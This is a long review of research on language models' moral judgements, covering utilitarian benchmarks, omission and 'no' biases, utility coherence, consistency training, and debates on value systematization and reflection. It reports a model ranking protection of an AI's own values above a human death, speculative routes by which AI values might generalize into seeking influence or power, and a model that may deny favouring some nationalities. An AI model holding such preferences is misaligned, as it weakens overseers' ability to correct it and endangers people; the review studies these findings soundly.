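Utilitarianism combines two ideas that psychologists measure separately. Impartial beneficence is concern for everyone's good, however distant they are, and instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard questionnaire with five statements about impartial beneficence and four about instrumental harm. One of the statements is close to Singer's conclusion about famine relief. Each model rated every statement 60 times, under six sets of instructions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The models are now old, but their answers are unusually easy to compare with people's answers.

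| Who answered | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| 282 members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Most of the models that gave consistent answers rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people do. Most also endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly, but these were mainly the smaller models. GPT-4 endorsed it almost exactly as much as the public did, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro endorsed it less. These results therefore give little sign that greater capability pushes models towards Singer's conclusion.

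Marraffini and colleagues call the typical combination an "artificial" morality, because it matches neither the public's views nor those of any particular school of philosophers. It is still coherent. Someone can believe that we should give generously to distant strangers and that we must not injure one person to help others, since Singer's argument is about what people should give up of their own.

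Models also seem to distinguish between kinds of harm as people do. *A moral Turing test* reports that, like people, two versions of the now very old GPT-3.5 were more reluctant to cause personal harm than impersonal harm.

Discussion weakens this reluctance. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. Each model answered both alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself that talked for six rounds and tried to agree. Being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80% in dilemmas about direct, personal harm, but made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas.

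Human groups shift in the same direction, and the best evidence suggests they do so because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found a different pattern for each model. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences, whereas groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst consequences. The role of impartial concern is unclear. The paper reports that this concern rose in groups overall, but its figures for individual models, as labelled, show it falling in five of the six.

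Discussion moved these copies of one model together towards accepting direct harm. This supports Dale and Saad's suggestion that the members of a parliament of AIs should reason and vote separately.

### Acts, omissions and the word "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that this bias was stronger in models than in people. They compared 285 Americans with four models that are now old: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models usually recommended doing nothing. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This suggests an aversion to acting in general, beyond any rule against doing harm.

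The same aversion affected how altruistic the models seemed. In dilemmas such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps a lot of people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or leaving things as they were. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. A learner that observed only cases where altruism required no action would conclude that the models were almost perfectly unselfish.

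*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias using 218 dilemmas, each written in two forms. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first form, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second. Among eight models, the share of dilemmas producing this pattern ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. These rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases likely to expose the bias.

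Answering "no" twice need not break the axioms of formal coherence, as long as the outcome descriptions include who acted.

Cheung and colleagues also found that models lean towards answering "no", a tendency that is much harder to defend. Using everyday dilemmas from Reddit, they asked whether someone would be wrong to do something and, separately, whether that person would be wrong not to do it. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a lean towards "no" in older models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

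Much of this may have little to do with morality. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, several of them from 2026, using 20 dilemmas. The trials varied the question, the answer labels and the order of the options independently to separate their effects. On a scale where the largest possible effect is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 against "yes". The word itself contributed 0.70, and the order of the options contributed 0.21.

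Models' views were fairly stable when Huang let them rate the options on a numerical scale or answer in their own words. Results from the two methods had a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. A learner that corrected the preference for the word "no" would therefore remove a habit of answering and keep the underlying moral view.

Ordinary checks can miss a related bias towards the affirmative verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna gave nearly balanced answers when Huang reversed the question, with an apparent bias of only 0.08. But it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter or symbol stood for it. Reversing "yes" and "no" cannot reveal this because one option is always affirmative.

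### Agreement with people as models grow

The broadest comparison with human choices uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 versions of language models. He estimated how much weight each version gave to nine factors, such as age, the number of lives and whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. He then measured the distance D between these weights and the human averages. It shrank with the model's size S roughly as

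D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance requires a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained half of the variation in distance. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, particularly small ones. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto accounted for size.

A model that is closer to the human averages is not necessarily more correct, because those averages include whatever prejudices people share. It is not necessarily more consistent either, since a model that always saved the most lives and ignored age would be perfectly consistent but quite far from the averages.

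Takemoto also found that larger models differed less from one another. He suggests that they may be converging on a moral outlook shared across their training data, or may just be getting more consistent and predictable. His data cannot distinguish these explanations. A researcher would need to test models on pairs of questions where people contradict themselves. Models would reproduce the contradictions if they were learning human values more accurately, and lose them if they were becoming more consistent.

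### Text, later training or consistency

Only one of these studies directly compares a model before and after chatbot training. In their final experiment, Cheung and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only on text, one that had also gone through the usual chatbot training, and one, called Centaur, that had also been trained on data on people's behaviour in psychology experiments. The chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the other two did not. All three began with the same text, so the text alone cannot explain the difference. Centaur's results suggest that whether further training produces these biases depends on what the training rewards.

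Maier attributes the biases to what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This is plausible, because raters may like cautious answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time cannot notice that it contradicts the answer to a reworded question. But the experiment covers only one family of models and does not separate the effect of ratings from that of written principles. Models without chatbot training also tend to give unreliable answers, which is why Takemoto mostly avoided them. Erratic answers can average out near the middle and hide a bias.

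Weaker evidence suggests that later training affects partiality. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond less to the details of a case than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models respond more. Larger models and more text would probably have moved both groups in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The companies' different training methods are a plausible explanation, but the companies also differ in many other ways.

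Pretraining text is the obvious source of the models' knowledge of partiality. It is full of people who protect their relatives, and a model needs to know this to predict what people will write. The crime-reporting study is consistent with models learning how people behave from this text and how to answer for themselves from later training. However, the study tested only finished models, and the text also contains many statements that crimes should be reported.

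The evidence for a tendency towards consistency is mixed. In each of the three families that Lee and colleagues could compare, the larger model showed less omission bias. The bias fell from 55% to 30% in Gemma, from 49% to 11% in Llama and from 27% to 17% in Qwen. Models in the same family usually have similar training, so this is better evidence than a comparison between companies, though Lee and colleagues warn that the training may still differ.

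They also tried to change the answers without new training. In one condition, the model had to state a general moral principle before answering. In another, it answered, imagined the same case with the default reversed, and answered again. The table gives the share of dilemmas in which each model chose inaction both times and, in brackets, the share in which it favoured the same outcome both times.

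| Model | Immediate answer | Principle first | Imagining the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% (44%) | 33% (63%) | 74% (25%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% (66%) | 6% (77%) | 55% (45%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% (71%) | 8% (74%) | 68% (31%) |

Stating a principle first, a mild form of pressure towards systematic coherence, made all three models more consistent. It also removed most of the larger Gemma model's preference for inaction, though some of those answers became a preference for acting in both cases, which rose from 5% to 18%. Imagining the reversed case backfired, which Lee and colleagues think happened because a model that has already given a cautious answer goes on to defend it, so the order of the steps may matter more than the comparison between cases.

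These experiments show that demanding principles from a model can weaken a human intuition within a single conversation, but not that ordinary training involves the same demand. In Huang's results, neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how much its answers depended on the form of the question, which counts against any general trend. Extended reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias against "yes" by 0.70 but left some biases in place in other models. Testing whether a model's preferences fit a single utility function would require many more comparisons between outcomes than these studies made.

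## How coherent are language models' values, and what does training for consistency do?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' preferences fit a single utility function by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The study asked each question several times, usually ten, and swapped the order of the options.

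They then fitted a formula that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It resembles the Bradley-Terry model but gives each outcome a spread σ as well as an average utility μ, so a model can be surer about some outcomes than others:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If A's average utility is 1 point higher than B's and both have a spread of 1, the model picks A 76% of the time. If both have a spread of 0.5, it picks A 92% of the time.

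More capable models were more coherent on every measure. Utilities fitted to some of their choices predicted their other choices better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random answers. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

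These figures depend partly on how the researchers treated order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that letter stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference that the question gave the models no other way to express. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then fit much better. This interpretation is sensible for near-ties, but the averaging removes one kind of inconsistency before they measure coherence. The philosophers whose verdicts changed with the order of the trolley cases would also look more coherent if researchers averaged their answers.

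### What the coherent models valued

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants. The curve often fitted very closely, although the researchers left out cases where the error was large. The curve levels off like the logarithmic one for the bird survey, so going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to a million. A model that applied this curve to gambles would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or a million.

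The curves also imply exchange rates between lives. On GPT-4o's curves, one Japanese life has about the same value as ten American lives, and one atheist's life has about the same value as ten Christians' lives. If two countries have the same a, a ten-to-one rate means that their values of b differ by about 2.3a, since ln(10) is about 2.3. The rate depends on the number of lives only if a differs between the countries.

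These rates don't seem to reflect a common human intuition. People who favour one nationality usually favour their own, but GPT-4o doesn't favour Americans, although an American company built it. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

These trade-offs are consistent with the axioms but conflict with the principle that all lives count equally. A model that endorses that principle yet treats one life as worth ten others lacks systematic coherence, which Mazeika and colleagues' tests of cycles and gambles do not measure.

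In their experiment on time discounting, each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed hyperbolic discounting, which can make a health ministry reverse its own plans. The answers of more capable models fitted hyperbolic discounting better and a constant discount rate worse. Every question included an immediate payment, so the experiment could not show whether a model would reverse a choice between two later payments.

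As formal coherence increased, then, at least one human pattern became clearer, and a model that was highly capable by the standards of early 2025 still valued lives very unequally. This is roughly what the axioms predict, since they don't rule out either pattern in preferences held at a single moment.

### Strengthening one option step by step

A utility function can fit one set of choices and still predict badly when the options change. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three better and three worse versions of each outcome, so an outcome about a recession could become a "ladder" of seven, from the deepest recession to the mildest. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement. This left 100 ladders.

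Each model compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers a rung to one of these outcomes should also prefer any better rung to it, so the win rate against that outcome should never fall as the rungs get better. Each model produced 3,000 series of seven win rates, and Ajayi and colleagues call a series monotone if the win rate never falls.

On average, only 59.5% were monotone. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model could rank a mild recession above a deep one and still be less likely to choose the mild one than the deep one when each was compared with some third outcome. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning before the answer. Its last column gives the share of series with a statistically reliable trend across the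 rungs.

| Model | Monotone, without and with reasoning | Reliable trend, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3%, 58.2% | 86.1%, 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1%, 74.3% | 82.3%, 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3%, 58.6% | 77.2%, 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0%, 80.1% | 63.5%, 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9%, 74.0% | 89.6%, 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5%, 70.7% | 79.1%, 75.8% |

Reasoning made every model except GLM-4.5 more consistent, and it helped GPT-5.4 Nano most. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

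A single small dip makes a series fail the test, and most series were close to monotone, so many of the failures were minor. But a flat series passes. A model that always chose the recession over a rival, however deep the recession, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat win rates. Reasoning also reduced the share of series with a reliable trend in all six models, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may be something like scope insensitivity.

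Models were most consistent about life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training text, which are greatest where people disagree. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

### Values that change with the task

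Chatbots rarely have to choose directly between two states of the world. More often they make choices while writing something a user wants, such as a news article or a school essay. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50 in five settings. The settings were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and simply answering the question. The models could reason before choosing in every setting.

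The broad ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of outcomes moved by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. Rankings of human lives and of outcomes affecting the model itself were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do this for any region in the news, Reddit or plain settings.

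Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, defined as the ratio between two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set at zero. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. A ten-to-one rate between nationalities in answers to a bare question may therefore be quite different in a news article. The bare question was also the second most unusual of the five settings, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

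In principle, a model could have one set of values and write each text as its likely author would. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The difference may not matter much to someone relying on the text, but it matters a lot to a value learner, because it determines whether the model gave contradictory answers to one question or answered five different questions.

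Researchers can also look for contradictions by asking a model to estimate the same quantity in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of someone's preferences about flights, flats or hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both cost $180. It should also estimate that the price of the second room could rise by $60 before the traveller stopped preferring it.

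The models often gave a different figure. Ford and colleagues assigned each item the dollar value that best fitted the answers, and in all six models the remaining errors were too large to be chance. Depending on the model, these errors averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the two routes clearly favoured opposite offers.

These are estimates of what somebody else wants, so they are not evidence about the models' own moral values. They matter because some systems already use a language model to turn a person's description of their preferences into a utility function. Such a system could overrule the person because of contradictions the language model introduced. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people might be just as inconsistent.

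Asking a model to follow one moral theory does not guarantee consistency either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists about variations on the same situation. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs they compared. But some of the variations introduced slightly different moral tensions, so a few of these contradictions may be reasonable differences in judgment.

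### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a very coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving people of a certain nationality. Other models compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written for low-ranked ones, without knowing which were which.

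| What differed between the two entries | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked highly, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from a preferred prize, while 25 showed a benefit from the appeal to make an effort. Even when offered the chance to save 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than with no prize. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

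The models wrote better when urged to, so they evidently weren't already doing their best whatever the prize, as a conscientious writer might. They might also have treated the sponsor as fictional, although harmful prizes did make their writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose those prizes because developers had probably trained models to avoid such causes, so the effect may come from that training rather than from anything like a utility function.

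Models' choices between outcomes are therefore doubtful evidence of what they would work towards. Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions do not remove this doubt, because naming a painting to save is still a choice between outcomes. It is similarly doubtful whether a learner's coherent ranking will control its behaviour. However, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available at the time.

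### Rewarding good arguments

So far the coherence in question has been a by-product of ordinary training. In October 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment that comes closer to training for it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They used a small version of Gemma 4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters, and trained it as follows:

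1. A larger model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic literary works. A logic program kept the 156 dilemmas in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
2. The researchers combined each dilemma with five moral theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism, which made 780 tasks.
3. For each task, the small model wrote eight answers arguing from the assigned theory.
4. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders and picked the better argument. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
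5. Training made the model more likely to write answers like the winners.

Training rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments and did not directly reward it for giving the same verdict twice, but it still became more consistent. The table shows its results on tests it had not trained on. The last column shows the original model's results when its prompt included four carefully chosen examples of good answers.

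| Test | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

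Training halved the flips on ambiguous dilemmas and made the advice much more direct. The model also used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" and "though" less often. But training did not make the model more independent of the user. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts builds on the easiest premise, which is usually the one in the prompt.

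They treat flips as a measure of consistency, and the last three tests in the table as measures of validity. But siding with the storyteller is also inconsistent, because if two flatmates each describe their quarrel, the model tells both that they are in the right. After training, the model's answers no longer depended on the order of the options, but they still depended on who was speaking. The consistency evidently did not carry over to judging other people's arguments either, where the model's choices changed with the order in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

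The training also could not have pushed the model far towards systematic coherence. It rewarded the model for defending five rival theories about the same dilemma, which teaches it to argue for each theory but gives it no reason to settle on one set of principles.

The fall in accuracy on fables is less worrying than it looks, because choosing the moral that a fable's author intended tests reading comprehension at least as much as moral judgement. The experiment is also limited because it used one small model, ran each version of the training only once, and had no people rate the model's arguments. The model scored its own advice for directness and for acceptance of users' framing, although a larger model confirmed the direction of both changes. Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, made the model about as consistent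 and slightly more inclined to side with the storyteller.

### Choosing which differences should not matter

Developers can also change a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data. Training raised the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the rate at which it named its highest-utility option in open questions fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The same method that measures a model's values can therefore supply a target for replacing them. The resulting values depend on that target, and six people simulated by one language model are a weak substitute for the public.

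Training models more directly for consistency seems to have worked better than rewarding arguments. Ajayi and colleagues point to a 2025 paper by Alex Irpan and others, *Consistency training helps stop sycophancy and jailbreaks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training.) Irpan and colleagues take a question, add something that should not affect the answer, such as the user's opinion, and train the model to respond as it would have without the addition. This directly targets the weakness that remained in the DeepMind experiment.

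The method works only if the developer knows what should not affect the answer. Few people would defend a verdict that depends on which option comes first or which flatmate is speaking. But a developer could apply the same training to pairs of dilemmas that differ only in whether the person in danger is a stranger or the agent's daughter. The model would learn to give the same answer to both, and a test that counted changed answers would record the loss of partiality as an improvement.

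## Is pressure towards coherence alignment or drift?

Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same answer whether the person in danger is a stranger or the agent's daughter. The parents whose judgements the model first learned might thank the developer for removing a bias, or they might feel the model no longer reflects their values. If they would not endorse the change, it is value drift. But people can endorse a change before it happens, after living with it, or only after years of reflection, and much of the dispute is about which of these endorsements should count.

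### What people would want on reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not help him. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes Fred's decision from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew better.

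In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because Fred's desire conflicts with his principle, and Fred himself would want to follow the principle.

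Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Coherent" here mainly means that different people's wishes agree, not that they obey the axioms. He describes three things that should make the AI more cautious:

- Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is.
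- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. A Bradley-Terry fit, by contrast, assigns scores no matter how contradictory the answers are.

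Yudkowsky's proposal still penalises inconsistency. He suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If most people favour their families but are confused about how far they may do so, a few committed, clear-headed impartialists could outweigh them. By the time he finished the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that such weighting rules belonged in the starting design.

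Some evidence suggests that people welcome this kind of correction. When they see that they have valued 200 polar bears no more than 100, they mostly change their answers. Edelman and colleagues give a larger example, the rejection of slavery. More general moral principles support that change, but a preference model can record it only as a shift in rankings. Yudkowsky expects that some practice people now consider normal will look as bad as slavery to their descendants. A learner that preserved every present judgement would preserve those mistakes.

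Incoherent values also make a model hard to trust. A patient cannot rely on a model whose advice about a risky operation depends on whether the question mentions the chance of survival or the chance of death. But this is a reason to remove only the inconsistencies that make a model unreliable, and not a preference such as always favouring the user's own child, which is predictable.

### How a simpler value can replace the old ones

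Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one way that pressure towards systematic coherence could go wrong. An agent learns to represent its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping what it already cares about, as physicists balance simplicity against fit to the data.

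His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone might start out valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. For AI systems he suggests several possibilities, including these:

| Values the system learned in training | Simpler value that could replace them |
|---|---|
| Forming emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
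| Curiosity, gaining access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what a person would have wanted in some idealised setting |

The last of these is close to Yudkowsky's proposal. Ngo accepts that systematization can be helpful but thinks it is hard to predict or detect. A system might not systematize its values until it faces an unfamiliar situation, like a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Dale and Saad had the same worry about debunking arguments that a system first encounters after release.

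Ngo also describes how a value can disappear because it doesn't fit with the others. If an agent brings all but one of its values under a single broad value, the remaining one becomes disproportionately complex, and a process that favours simplicity may discard it. Partiality seems likely to be lost this way. A learner could group generosity, fairness and concern about suffering under "increase everyone's welfare", and loyalty to one's own child would then be an exception that adds complexity.

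Ngo calls the theory speculative. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because they will have more memory and data and so less need for simplicity. The DeepMind experiment that rewarded good arguments doesn't provide the evidence the theory lacks, because its model became steadier without settling on one set of principles.

### Why would anyone simplify their values?

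One commenter on Ngo's post objects that an agent that wants X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to switch to wanting a simple value W just because W generates all three. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy because that helps them both, but would still be doing it out of love for Alice and Bob. The commenter thinks that people come to value an abstraction for its own sake because they forget why they adopted it, and that an ideal agent would not forget.

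Ngo replies that real values are rarely so well defined. A person may think that pulling a lever to divert a trolley is right, that pushing someone onto the tracks is wrong, and that killing with a lever is no different from killing by hand. They have no procedure for resolving the conflict until they systematize their values. He expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

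This shows why an agent might change its values, but not why it would make them simpler. Another commenter points out that the agent could add an exception for each conflict, such as "in this situation, rule X wins". Skilled chess players do something similar as they learn when the usual principles don't apply. Ngo's mechanism therefore works only if the agent prefers simplicity and also has to make decisions.

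Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, asks where that preference comes from. People often just follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time, so why do they ever simplify their morality? He offers four possible reasons:

- To reason explicitly about their values, people have to put them in a form simple enough to work with.
- Moral philosophers may gain status from theories that are simple and match many intuitions.
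- Simple values make it easier to show others that one holds the approved ones.
- Simplicity works well for beliefs about the world, and people may carry the habit over to values, where it may not make sense.

Only the first explanation gives people a good reason to simplify, and only to simplify their descriptions of their values, not the values themselves. The other three resemble debunking arguments against the preference for simple principles. If philosophers prefer such principles because they bring status, that preference deserves no more trust than the intuitions it overrules. Dai is unsure how any of this applies to AI. Models that learn from human moral philosophy could plausibly pick up this preference.

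### Moral truths that do not form a system

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) questions whether pressure towards coherence suits ethics. Optimists about language models often assume that truths are consistent and linked by inference, so a model can use the ones it knows to fill gaps and correct errors. If a map gives the wrong distance between two towns, for example, the distances to other towns can expose the mistake. Queloz draws on value pluralism to argue that moral truths need not be linked in this way.

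Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one. Suppose a newspaper editor has a true and important story that would humiliate a private person. Publishing it would be unkind, but suppressing it would keep the truth from readers. Honesty and kindness both matter, but that does not determine what she should do. A learner with no human judgement about her case may be unable to work one out from the judgements it has. An isolated judgement may also be correct, so a learner that discards judgements because they don't fit the rest may discard true ones.

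This is a serious objection to using simplicity as evidence in ethics. It is a weaker objection to formal coherence, because a pluralist can avoid cyclic preferences and treat some options as incomparable. It also doesn't justify keeping any particular intuition, since prejudices can be isolated from other values too.

In another 2025 paper, Queloz identifies five reasons for wanting thought to be systematic and argues that they should also determine when and how far to systematize. This seems a better rule than always preferring the simpler set of values. A benefits office has to explain its decisions and treat similar applicants alike, so it has a strong reason to use a few clear principles, while someone deciding how to comfort a friend has much less need of them.

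### When a clear measure takes over

People can also lose values by adopting a clearer version of them. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners with a friend when they hadn't met their daily step goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it.

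He calls this value capture. It happens when someone has rich or half-formed values, their surroundings offer a simple version of them, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. His main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* ranked them, schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could, and many schools gave up missions that the formula did not reward.

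Captured values are attractive because they are, in Nguyen's words, "clear, coherent, and shared". He thinks they can harm even people who adopt them willingly, because a measure designed for a large institution will rarely suit one person's life. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard grades of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead.

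Nguyen accepts some uses of measures. Someone can count steps to get fitter, check after a few months whether they feel better, and stop if they don't. They are still judging the measure by their richer idea of health. In what he calls application capture, people go on describing their values in the old terms but use the measure to decide every case. An academic may still say that she cares about truth but judge her papers only by their citations.

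A reward model's score can play the same role in training. The developer may want a chatbot to be kind, but training raises the score, which reflects only what raters rewarded. Users may then adopt the chatbot's version of their values. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what users wanted from what they accepted at the model's suggestion. Users' later approval is therefore weak evidence that the model understood them.

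### Someone has to choose how to reflect

Appealing to what people would want on reflection does not avoid this problem, because there are many ways to reflect. A woman might think alone for a year, debate with people who disagree with her, or live among the people her choices affect. Each could leave her with different values, and so could reading the same books in a different order. Knowing every relevant fact would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, but it would not determine how much weight she should give simplicity when her principles conflict with her feelings.

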